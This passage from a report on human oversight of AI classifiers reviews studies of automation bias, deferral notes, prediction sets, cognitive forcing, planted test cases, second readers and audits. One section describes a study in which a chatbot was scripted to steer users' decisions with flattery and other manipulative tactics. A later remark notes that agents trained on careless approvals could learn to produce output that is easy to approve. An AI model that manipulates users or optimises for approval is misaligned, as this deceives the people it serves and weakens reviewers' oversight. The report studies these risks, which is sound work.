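| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores was better than showing them, because it led to about the same share of missed treatments and far fewer unneeded ones. But clinicians still missed significantly more treatments than they had without AI, and for this condition a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unneeded one. The seven-point difference in accuracy between no AI and withheld scores could be due to chance.

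The note seems to have made clinicians worse at telling which patients needed treatment. They gave about as many unneeded treatments as before, and would have given fewer if the note had only made them more reluctant to treat. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for missed treatments of 22% to 42% without AI and 31% to 53% with withheld scores. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, and no group worked without AI for all nine cases, so tiredness could explain part of the change.

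Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the model had found no sign of the disease. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians to answer a question correctly before continuing. The right answer was that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but people may not remember this six patients later. The second explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and may think less about heart failure if the screen gives no score for it.

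Clinicians rated the difficulty of each case from 1 to 4, and the average rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with withheld scores. They also missed more treatments with withheld scores. The rise in perceived difficulty is small, but the result counts against a general rule that people do better when a note makes a case seem harder.

Experience with decision-support tools may help. Clinicians who had used such tools in practice missed treatments 2 percentage points more often when scores were withheld than when they worked without AI. For clinicians who had not used them, the increase was 13 points. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older people.

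The experiment tested withholding under unusually favorable conditions. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose incorrect scores to hide, then added enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the hidden scores. A confidence score is a much cruder guide to which predictions are wrong. In the worked example, 55% of the model's predictions on routed cases are right, so withholding them all would hide more right answers than wrong ones. Withholding would then prevent less harm, and clinicians would still have to interpret the note.

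### Fact-checking with a stated probability

The two experiments above give reasons to hide an uncertain prediction, but the best policy in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was to show it.

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, had no web access. Participants saw its calibrated probability that each statement was true, rather than a plain "true" or "false". In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with this probability on the screen. The researchers used the results to design five policies, then tested them on new participants.

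| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No assessment of the individual statement | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

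Seeing the AI's probability raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points when they decided every statement, but by only 0.2 points when they decided just the uncertain ones, a difference that could be chance. An organisation should therefore not assume that showing predictions will help as much on routed cases as it does across all cases, because much of the overall benefit comes from confident predictions that reviewers in a routing system never see.

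The argument for showing the probability depends on how accuracy varies with it. Let V(x) be the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a probability of x that it is true. In the first stage, V was about 0.73 at x = 0.24, 0.64 at 0.57 and 0.79 at 0.81. Suppose half the statements in a batch have a probability of 0.24 and half have 0.81. People who saw the separate probabilities would be right on about 76% of the batch, while people who saw only the average, 0.525, would be right on about 63%. More detail helps whenever V is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward as it does here.

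The best policy sent people the statements with probabilities between 0.33 and 0.69. V is nearly flat over that range, so a person does about equally well whether the screen shows 0.4, 0.6 or their average. This is why showing the probability, though the best policy in theory, made almost no difference in practice.

Showing less would be better if predictions greatly reduced people's effort, because V might then curve the other way. Participants spent about 48 seconds per statement on average without AI. Seeing the AI's probability reduced the time by about seven seconds for statements it rated above 0.75, but by only about one second for those between 0.25 and 0.75, where the uncertain prediction gave them little reason to stop checking.

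Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how people combined the AI's probability with what they had found themselves. Participants gave the AI roughly the right weight but trusted their own evidence too much. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their use of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight, so an organisation cannot assume that professional reviewers will use a probability as these participants did.

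When the model is more accurate, changing the message to reviewers can improve results less. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. From the first-stage results, the researchers estimate that the best policy with this model would send people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and would beat full automation by only 0.4 points. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, which the researchers did not test in a new experiment.

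### Learning what a confidence score means

A confidence score helps a reviewer only if the reviewer knows how to read it. Many models are overconfident, so a reviewer may need to learn that a particular model's "80%" means closer to 60%. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn this from experience.

The 200 participants briefly watched moving dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so watching them was no help and participants had to rely on the score. The AI was right half the time. Its scores were centred on 50% for one group, too high for a second and too low for a third. For the fourth group the scores were reversed, so a high score meant the AI was probably wrong.

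| Scores | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low. Li and Steyvers describe the process with a formula in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

log-odds that the person thinks the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence.

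Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its scores. In the group with inflated scores, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while the average w rose from about 0.6 to about 2.8. A person with the average b and w would have taken a stated confidence of 60% to mean a 70% chance that the AI was right at the start, but only about a 32% chance by the end.

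Reversed scores were much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most people start out believing that higher confidence means higher accuracy, and many still believed it after 50 trials.

Reviewers of routed cases would find it harder than these participants did to learn how the AI's scores relate to its accuracy. The scores in the study separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99 before rounding, while the best method in Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests of language models reached 0.689. Routed cases also cover only part of the score range, which leaves less of a pattern to notice. And participants saw the correct answer within seconds, whereas a fraud reviewer may wait weeks to learn it or never find out.

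An organisation could save reviewers much of this work by calibrating the scores before showing them. It could also give reviewers past routed cases with known answers to practise on, so they learn how reliable the model is on the kind of case they will receive.

### Short lists of possible answers

When there are many classes, the screen can show the reviewer several plausible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction is a natural way to make this list because it gives longer lists for harder cases.

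Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, gave lists of candidate categories to 2,751 people recruited online, who sorted photographs into 16 categories. Without the lists, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. Participants had to choose from the list in a strict version of the system, while a lenient version also let them choose "Other" and give a different answer. They were more accurate with the strict version across the range of list lengths that worked well.

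*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains this result by comparing two kinds of error. The strict version guarantees a mistake whenever the right answer is missing from the list. People in the lenient version sometimes found the right answer in those cases, but more often they got a case wrong when the right answer was on the list.

The result depends on lists that nearly always contain the right answer. For an unfamiliar case such as the heatstroke report, no possible list contains the right answer, so even a strict list needs a "none of these" option, though reviewers may sometimes misuse it.

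*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested lists of predicted labels on images that the model handled badly. In the study, 600 people labeled photographs from 1,000 classes. Many of the photographs were damaged with effects such as blur, snow and frost. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten, or a conformal list, and could always give their own answer. The table shows accuracy on the hardest damaged images.

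| Average length of the conformal list | No prediction | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 classes | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 classes | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In both rows, people who saw only the model's top answer did worse than people who saw no prediction, as with the camera-trap images. The conformal list nearly doubled accuracy in the first row but made no difference in the second, where participants had to look through about 91 classes. The top ten did the most harm in the second row, where it contained the right answer only 20% of the time, compared with 60% in the first. Each row covers only ten photographs, so the differences between the rows may partly reflect which photographs Zhang and colleagues chose.

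On easy damaged images, the order was reversed. Accuracy was 89.6% with the top answer, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with the conformal list. A single answer is quicker to check and was usually right, but a routing system would normally classify images like these automatically.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared the two kinds of list more directly, on three tasks. People were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of a fixed length, even though both kinds contained the right answer equally often. The conformal lists were shorter on average, and their length showed how uncertain the model was. People also answered fastest with conformal lists on two of the tasks, but on the third, which involved labelling emotions, they were fastest with no list.

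Lists of possible labels help little with yes-or-no decisions, because a list that contains both "fraud" and "legitimate" gives the reviewer no information beyond the fact that the model deferred.

### Why the results differ

The gap in accuracy between people and the model explains part of the disagreement between these results. The misleading scores shown to clinicians were right only about 10% of the time, while clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time. Seeing the scores lowered their accuracy by 12 points, so by the formula above, they followed the model in about 23% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. In the fact-checking experiment, people were only about 3.5 points more accurate than the AI on the statements they received. If they had followed the AI at the same rate, they would have lost less than a point on those statements.

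Participants in the fact-checking experiment could also see how uncertain the AI was. A probability of 0.55 gives a person little reason to change their mind, but "AI model predicts no animal present" doesn't show whether the model is nearly certain or barely above 50%. The clinicians did see scores, but in cases where the model was badly wrong, so a high score could be as misleading as a plain prediction.

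Another difference is where people got their information. In the camera-trap experiment, people and the model were given the same image, and a distant animal was hard for both to see. The fact-checkers could search the web, while GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training. Within the true statements and within the false ones, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was 0.2 or less. A second opinion is more useful when it is based on different evidence, and a person who can look up the answer depends less on the model's guess.

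The conflicting results for the deferral note probably have more to do with what else was on the screen. The camera-trap task had one question per image, so the note applied to the whole decision. The clinicians had three questions per patient and saw the model's answers to some of them. Jabbour and colleagues point out this difference, and it fits their suggestion that the visible answers drew attention away from the missing ones. This is still a guess, because no experiment has varied only the number of questions.

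### Writing and testing the message

For a single yes-or-no question, this evidence suggests it is safest to tell the reviewer that the model deferred, without showing its prediction. Showing a calibrated probability is also reasonable if reviewers have their own sources of information, though it may not help much. With many classes, the evidence better supports showing a short conformal list than a single answer. Xu and colleagues' top-2 assistance also helped individuals on hard questions.

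The note should explain what deferral means, because reviewers could misread "deferred" on its own, as the clinicians may have. For a suspicious payment, it could read: "The model's prediction was too uncertain to use. About half of payments like this one turn out to be fraud." The second sentence has to be true of the organisation's own routed cases, not of its payments in general.

Forms with several questions need more care, because the model may answer some and defer on others. The organisation could hide all the model's answers until the reviewer has answered the deferred questions. This is one way to require a judgement first, and it would hide the scores that may have distracted the clinicians.

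An organisation can test its message by randomly giving different versions to reviewers on routed cases and later establishing the right answers. It would need about 3,000 decisions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one from 58.4% to 61.9%. It should count misses and false alarms separately, because a test that measured only accuracy would not have revealed the clinicians' extra missed treatments.

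## Ways to make reviewers check

Withholding the model's prediction stops reviewers from copying it but does not make them look closely, and some organisations will want reviewers to see the prediction. Designers have tried slowing reviewers down, warning them, explaining the model's answer, training them, planting test cases and adding a second reviewer. In nearly all the experiments on these methods, participants got advice on every case, not just on cases where a model was unsure.

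### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is any design that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors used it before AI, in checklists and in "diagnostic time-outs", when they pause to reconsider. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people follow or ignore a system based on a general impression of how good it is and rarely weigh each suggestion on its merits, so a design has to interrupt them at the moment of decision.

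Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

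| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but they did not significantly raise accuracy across all the questions. The figures imply that accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The AI got three-quarters of the questions right, so this loss nearly cancelled the gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out that the forcing designs reduced reliance on correct advice.

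Forcing could help more in a review queue, where the model is wrong more often. If the same rates held for a model that was wrong on 45% of cases, as in the worked example, accuracy would be about 49% with forcing, 43% with advice shown immediately and 44% with no AI. Forcing is more accurate than hiding the advice in this projection because the participants were less accurate than the AI. In the worked example, reviewers are more accurate than the model on routed cases, so hiding its answer would be better.

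Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Participants who liked and trusted the system less also did better when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how willing people are to use it. But people may also like the system less because they noticed its mistakes.

There is only weak evidence that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding mental work. In the same study, only those people clearly improved on the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, when the AI was wrong. But both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient.

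### The heart-sound experiment

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forcing would help people notice that an AI had started to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants were told in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

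The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

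Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not help overall, and in the last block the group that judged first scored 52%, while the other group scored 65%. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so these percentages also show how often participants overrode its wrong recommendations. The 13-point gap alone could be due to chance, although the two groups' results across all four blocks did differ significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

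Afterwards, only six of the 48 people (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed it.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that judged before seeing the AI's recommendation, the accuracy of first answers held steady across the blocks, but confidence in them fell, and fell sooner than trust in the AI did. The 96% figure may have encouraged this self-doubt. Participants also got no feedback, so when they disagreed with the AI they could not find out which answer was right.

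The experiment's design limits what it can show about hospitals. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no other clinical information. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. The last block combined two faults, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A real system might also fail more gradually, which would be harder to notice.

The middle blocks are the most relevant to a review queue, because their AI was right 50% or 60% of the time, about as often as the worked example's model is on routed cases. In both blocks, participants with AI advice were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people judging alone. These participants had to find out for themselves that the AI was unreliable, but an organisation can tell reviewers from the start how often its model is right on routed cases.

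The type of error may explain why forcing helped with meals and not with heart sounds. Forcing gives people a reason to check, which helps only if checking can settle the question. When the simulated AI was wrong about a meal, it had failed to recognise an ingredient visible in the picture, so anyone who looked carefully could catch the mistake. Someone unsure about a faint heart murmur may still be unsure after listening again.

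### Warnings and wording

Reading a warning takes reviewers less effort than giving a forced answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to steer people's choices with tactics such as flattery. In one group, software monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected such a tactic. This group followed the chatbot's steering in 53.7% of decisions, compared with 71.7% for people who got no warnings.

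Another group had to write a reply to each warning, and their results did not differ detectably from those of people who saw no warnings. Each group had only 30 people, too few to establish that writing replies made the warnings less effective, but the result adds to the evidence that more effort does not always mean better checking. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI.

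A change of wording worked better in a similar task. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI flagged a feature of the case without recommending anything, their decisions stayed unbiased. A bank could likewise write "first payment to this account" instead of "block this payment". But reviewers who are less influenced by wrong flags may also be less influenced by correct ones.

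Warnings can also make people reject more advice overall without helping them tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in images. A standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task. But they generally did not improve people's choices about when to rely on the AI, and some participants became more confident after choosing badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, also found mixed results, and several measures had no effect or a harmful one.

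The chatbot warnings appeared only when the software detected a problem. A general warning in a review queue would appear on every case, so it could lose its effect in the same way as a note about deferral.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a larger experiment. In it, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs, and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions. Some participants answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw it from the start, then reconsidered their answers with it hidden.

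Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, either among untrained participants or among physicians. Xu, Hu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, because participants who saw the AI first seemed more deferential. Participants counted as deferential if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. Among untrained participants, the deferential share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who received written explanations.

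This measure is crude for the physicians. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI was wrong on two or three of each physician's 12 cases. At 11.5% accuracy, about three in four physicians would have missed all the cases the AI got wrong, and so counted as deferential, even if they had ignored the AI.

Reviewers may catch more of the model's errors if they decide each case before seeing its prediction, but the evidence is mixed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own decision, but the heart-sound experiment found no benefit. Recording the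 reviewer's judgement first also helps the organisation measure over-reliance, but it takes longer because the reviewer has to decide each case twice.

### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer see when the model's reasoning is wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The dermatology experiment compared four displays. All four showed the AI's prediction and its confidence, and three added an explanation: a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much AI assistance changed the accuracy of people without medical training, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the other two, is how often the AI would have to be right for its help to outweigh its harm.

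| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, and the AI accuracy needed to break even was nearly the same for every display. Explanations therefore made people follow the AI more without making them much better at judging when to follow it. Every display helped on average because the AI in this experiment was right on 83% of the images. If the same effects held for a model that was right on only 55% of routed cases, every display would lower accuracy by about two points.

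Wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and they found that medical students given the same cases deferred more. But the physicians got so few cases right to begin with that their accuracy had little room to fall. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment is a better guide to whether experts resist wrong advice, because unassisted accuracy there was probably much higher. Even the most experienced radiologists in that experiment were usually wrong when the AI was wrong.

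Explanations are more likely to help if they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people accept an answer unchecked when checking would take more effort than it seems worth. Suppose a bank's software flags a payment and adds, "This payment does not fit the customer's usual pattern." The reviewer would have to read months of transactions to check that. If the software instead links to the customer's last three payments to the same account, the reviewer can see within seconds that the payment is routine.

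Some evidence supports this distinction. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a study of language models in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained noticeable inconsistencies, both of which gave them something to check.

### Training and planted test cases

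Training adds no time to each case, but warning people about bias in advance seems to do little by itself. In the chatbot experiment, people who had read a briefing on manipulative tactics reported more of those tactics but followed the chatbot about as often as people who had not read it. Buçinca and colleagues also cite studies of medical diagnosis in which measures applied while doctors were making a decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about common pitfalls.

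Practice with feedback is more promising, because participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned from it to correct for inflated confidence scores. An organisation can provide this feedback by mixing old cases with known answers into the queue.

Airports test X-ray screeners with a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots the object learns immediately that it was a test. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, screeners would otherwise get little feedback because real threats are rare. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take further training.

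*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases also help people find real ones. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and earlier attempts to prevent this, such as making people wait before they could answer, had mostly failed. In one experiment, 81 students searched screens of letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10% of ordinary screens. The researchers then mixed 50 planted screens with 150 ordinary ones. Every planted screen contained a target, and on 80% of them it was the same letter.

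On the ordinary screens, students found the frequently planted letter 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%. Their detection rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier version, students became no better at finding a letter that never appeared on the planted screens. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the difference. Planted cases therefore seem to teach people what to look for more than they make them search thoroughly.

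Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback on planted cases. Students who received it found 75.1% of targets, compared with 68.0% for those who did not. But these averages include a control block without planted cases or feedback, and the feedback group's advantage was not significantly larger in the block with planted cases. That group may simply have been better at the task.

The benefit may not carry over to a review queue, where the cases reviewers need to catch are usually less rare than bombs in baggage. Planted cases would still be a good way to measure over-reliance. An organisation can plant cases that the model got wrong, show the wrong prediction as usual, and count how often reviewers accept it. A hundred planted cases would easily distinguish the two rates in the earlier example, 55% with copying and 25% without, and would add 10% to a queue of 1,000.

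The software must keep decisions on planted cases from taking effect, so that nobody blocks a real customer's card as part of a test. Planted cases also contain only the kinds of error that someone has already found, so good scores on them don't show that reviewers would catch a new type of fraud.

### A second reviewer who cannot see the first decision

Another option is to have two people decide each case and send disagreements to a third. Breast-screening programmes in many European countries have two people read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports results for 99,013 mammograms where neither reader knew the other's decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, or about one for every 1,200 extra readings.

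A second reader adds less if they can see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the mammograms of 1.1 million women at 43 centres in England. Some of the centres hid the first reader's decision from the second. Among women attending for the first time, the second reader agreed with a decision to recall 74.7% of the time if they could see it and 69.8% if they could not. Seeing a decision not to recall made no difference to agreement. The extra agreement on recalls matters because most centres required a third opinion only if the two readers disagreed.

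After third opinions, centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second recalled slightly fewer women, 3.96% compared with 4.16%, and found about as many cancers. But hiding the decision may not explain the lower recall rate, because first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier decision to see. The centres must have differed in other ways, a problem Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence that second readers lean towards a recall they can see is stronger than their evidence that hiding the first decision improves screening.

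Second review takes a lot of work for each additional right answer. In the worked example, a single reviewer gets 750 of 1,000 routed cases right. Suppose the cases are yes-or-no questions, all reviewers are right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If two people decide every case and a third settles disagreements, they get about 844 right. That takes 1,375 extra reviews, or about 15 for each additional right answer. If the second reviewer can see the first answer and copies it in a random 40% of cases, the gain drops from 94 to 56. In practice, reviewers tend to make the same mistakes on hard cases, so the gain would probably be smaller.

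To reduce the number of reviews, a team could hide the model's prediction from the first reviewer and call in a second only when the first disagrees with the model. Under the same assumptions, this takes 475 extra reviews but adds only 19 correct answers, or one for every 25 extra reviews. A model that is right 55% of the time disagrees with correct answers too often to be a useful check on them. Second reviews would be better saved for cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

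The software also has to hide the first answer from the second reader. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers choose to see it.

### Choosing measures for a review queue

Few of these measures have been tested directly on cases that a model deferred. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, came close by testing an AI that gave advice on only some of a series of personal finance decisions. People who rated their own expertise highly accepted its advice more often than similar people who got advice every time, while people who rated their expertise low tended to accept it less. But the AI withheld advice at random, not when it was uncertain, and all its advice was sound. The experiment therefore shows how selective advice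 affects people's willingness to accept it, not whether they catch errors.

The table separates advice that rests on experiments with deferred cases from advice that relies on inference.

| What a designer could do | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Hide the prediction on a yes-or-no question and say that the model deferred | Experiments with deferred cases: helped with camera-trap images, but clinicians missed more treatments than without AI |
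| Tell reviewers how often the model is right on routed cases | Inferred from the heart-sound experiment, where participants knew only the 96% figure |
| If reviewers see the prediction, record their own answer first | Inferred from experiments with advice on every case, which conflict |
| Link to evidence the reviewer can check quickly, and leave out persuasive explanations | Inferred from experiments with advice on every case |
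| Plant known model errors and count how many reviewers catch | Inferred from airport screening and searches for letters |
| Add a second reviewer who cannot see the first answer, for the costliest cases | Inferred from breast screening, where two people read every mammogram |

An organisation could start by hiding the prediction and stating the model's accuracy on routed cases, since both take almost no staff time. If reviewers do see predictions, the organisation can then use planted cases to check whether over-reliance is common enough to justify making reviewers answer before they see the prediction, or adding a second reviewer.

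## Errors that skip review, loss of skill, and legal duties

Even a perfect reviewer cannot correct an error in a case that the model never sends them. In the worked example, the model makes 630 errors, and 180 of them are among the 9,000 cases it decides automatically. The model was confident but wrong in those 180 cases, as it was about the heatstroke report.

### Random audits of automatic decisions

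Organisations learn of some of these errors through complaints. A customer will probably call the bank if it blocks an honest payment, but a thief will not report a fraudulent payment that went through. Complaints therefore reveal false positives far more often than false negatives. To learn its real error rate, an organisation has to audit a random sample of its automatic decisions, as Deng suggests for payments.

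Finding no errors in a sample of 300 cases shows with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 90 errors among 9,000 automatic decisions. This upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

In the worked example, the model is wrong on 2% of its automatic decisions, so an audit of 300 would find about six errors. Six errors would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3% for the error rate, or between 65 and 390 errors in the whole automatic stream. This estimate is imprecise, but the audit can still detect a large change in the error rate. An organisation that investigates whenever an audit finds 11 or more errors would do so about 89% of the time if accuracy had fallen from 98% to 95%, and about 4% of the time if it were still 98%. The organisation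 has to repeat the audit because models can become overconfident when the data change.

An audit measures errors but corrects few of them. The 300 checks add 30% to the reviewers' workload and leave about 174 of the 180 errors uncorrected.

Rare errors are harder to measure. In the earlier fraud example, software cleared 9,500 payments, including 15 frauds. A random sample of 300 would contain no frauds 62% of the time. The bank can do better by sampling risky payments more heavily, provided it records each payment's chance of selection. It might check 10% of the 500 cleared payments with the highest fraud probabilities and 1% of the other 9,000, which takes 140 checks. Each fraud found among the risky payments counts as 10 and each one among the rest counts as 100, which keeps the estimate right on average.

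Auditors also make mistakes. If the model got six cases wrong in a sample of 300, an auditor who is right on 97% of yes-or-no cases will disagree with it about 15 times, and about nine of those disagreements will be the auditor's own errors. Someone else has to settle the disagreements, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did with its injury codes, or the model's measured error rate will be more than twice its real one.

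### What an override rate shows

When reviewers can see the model's predictions, managers often track the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject a prediction. A low rate may mean that the model is good or that the reviewers are passive. In the worked example, with yes-or-no questions, independent reviewers would override the model on 47.5% of routed cases. If they copied its answer on a random 40% of cases, the rate would fall to 28.5%. The rate would also be 28.5% if the model were right on 93% of routed cases and the reviewers copied nothing and were right 75% of the time.

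| | Model right on 55%, reviewers copy 40% | Model right on 93%, reviewers copy nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Overrides that are right | 71% | 18% |
| Model's errors that reviewers accept | 55% | 25% |

To tell the two apart, the organisation needs correct answers for a sample of routed cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the model. Checking only the overrides would measure the second row but not the third. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes an analysis by de Véricourt and Gürkan in which such selective checking can prevent supervisors from learning whether a machine is better than they are. The organisation can measure the third row directly by planting cases with known model errors.

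Other records are easier to collect but less conclusive. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but a review queue can produce the same records. Guidance from the financial centre Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) recommends recording why reviewers accepted or rejected output and flagging reviewers who routinely agree with it.

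A fast reviewer may be skilled, so these signs show where to look but do not prove passivity. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to the measure. Staff who know their manager tracks review time can leave a case open while they do something else.

Passive review can also make the next version of the model worse if the organisation trains it on reviewers' decisions. In the worked example, independent reviewers would confirm about 110 of the model's 450 errors on routed cases. If reviewers copied the model's answer in 40% of cases, they would confirm about 250, and all of those errors would be labelled as correct in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop in agents, where training on careless approvals could reward output that is easy to approve.

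### Unequal effects on groups

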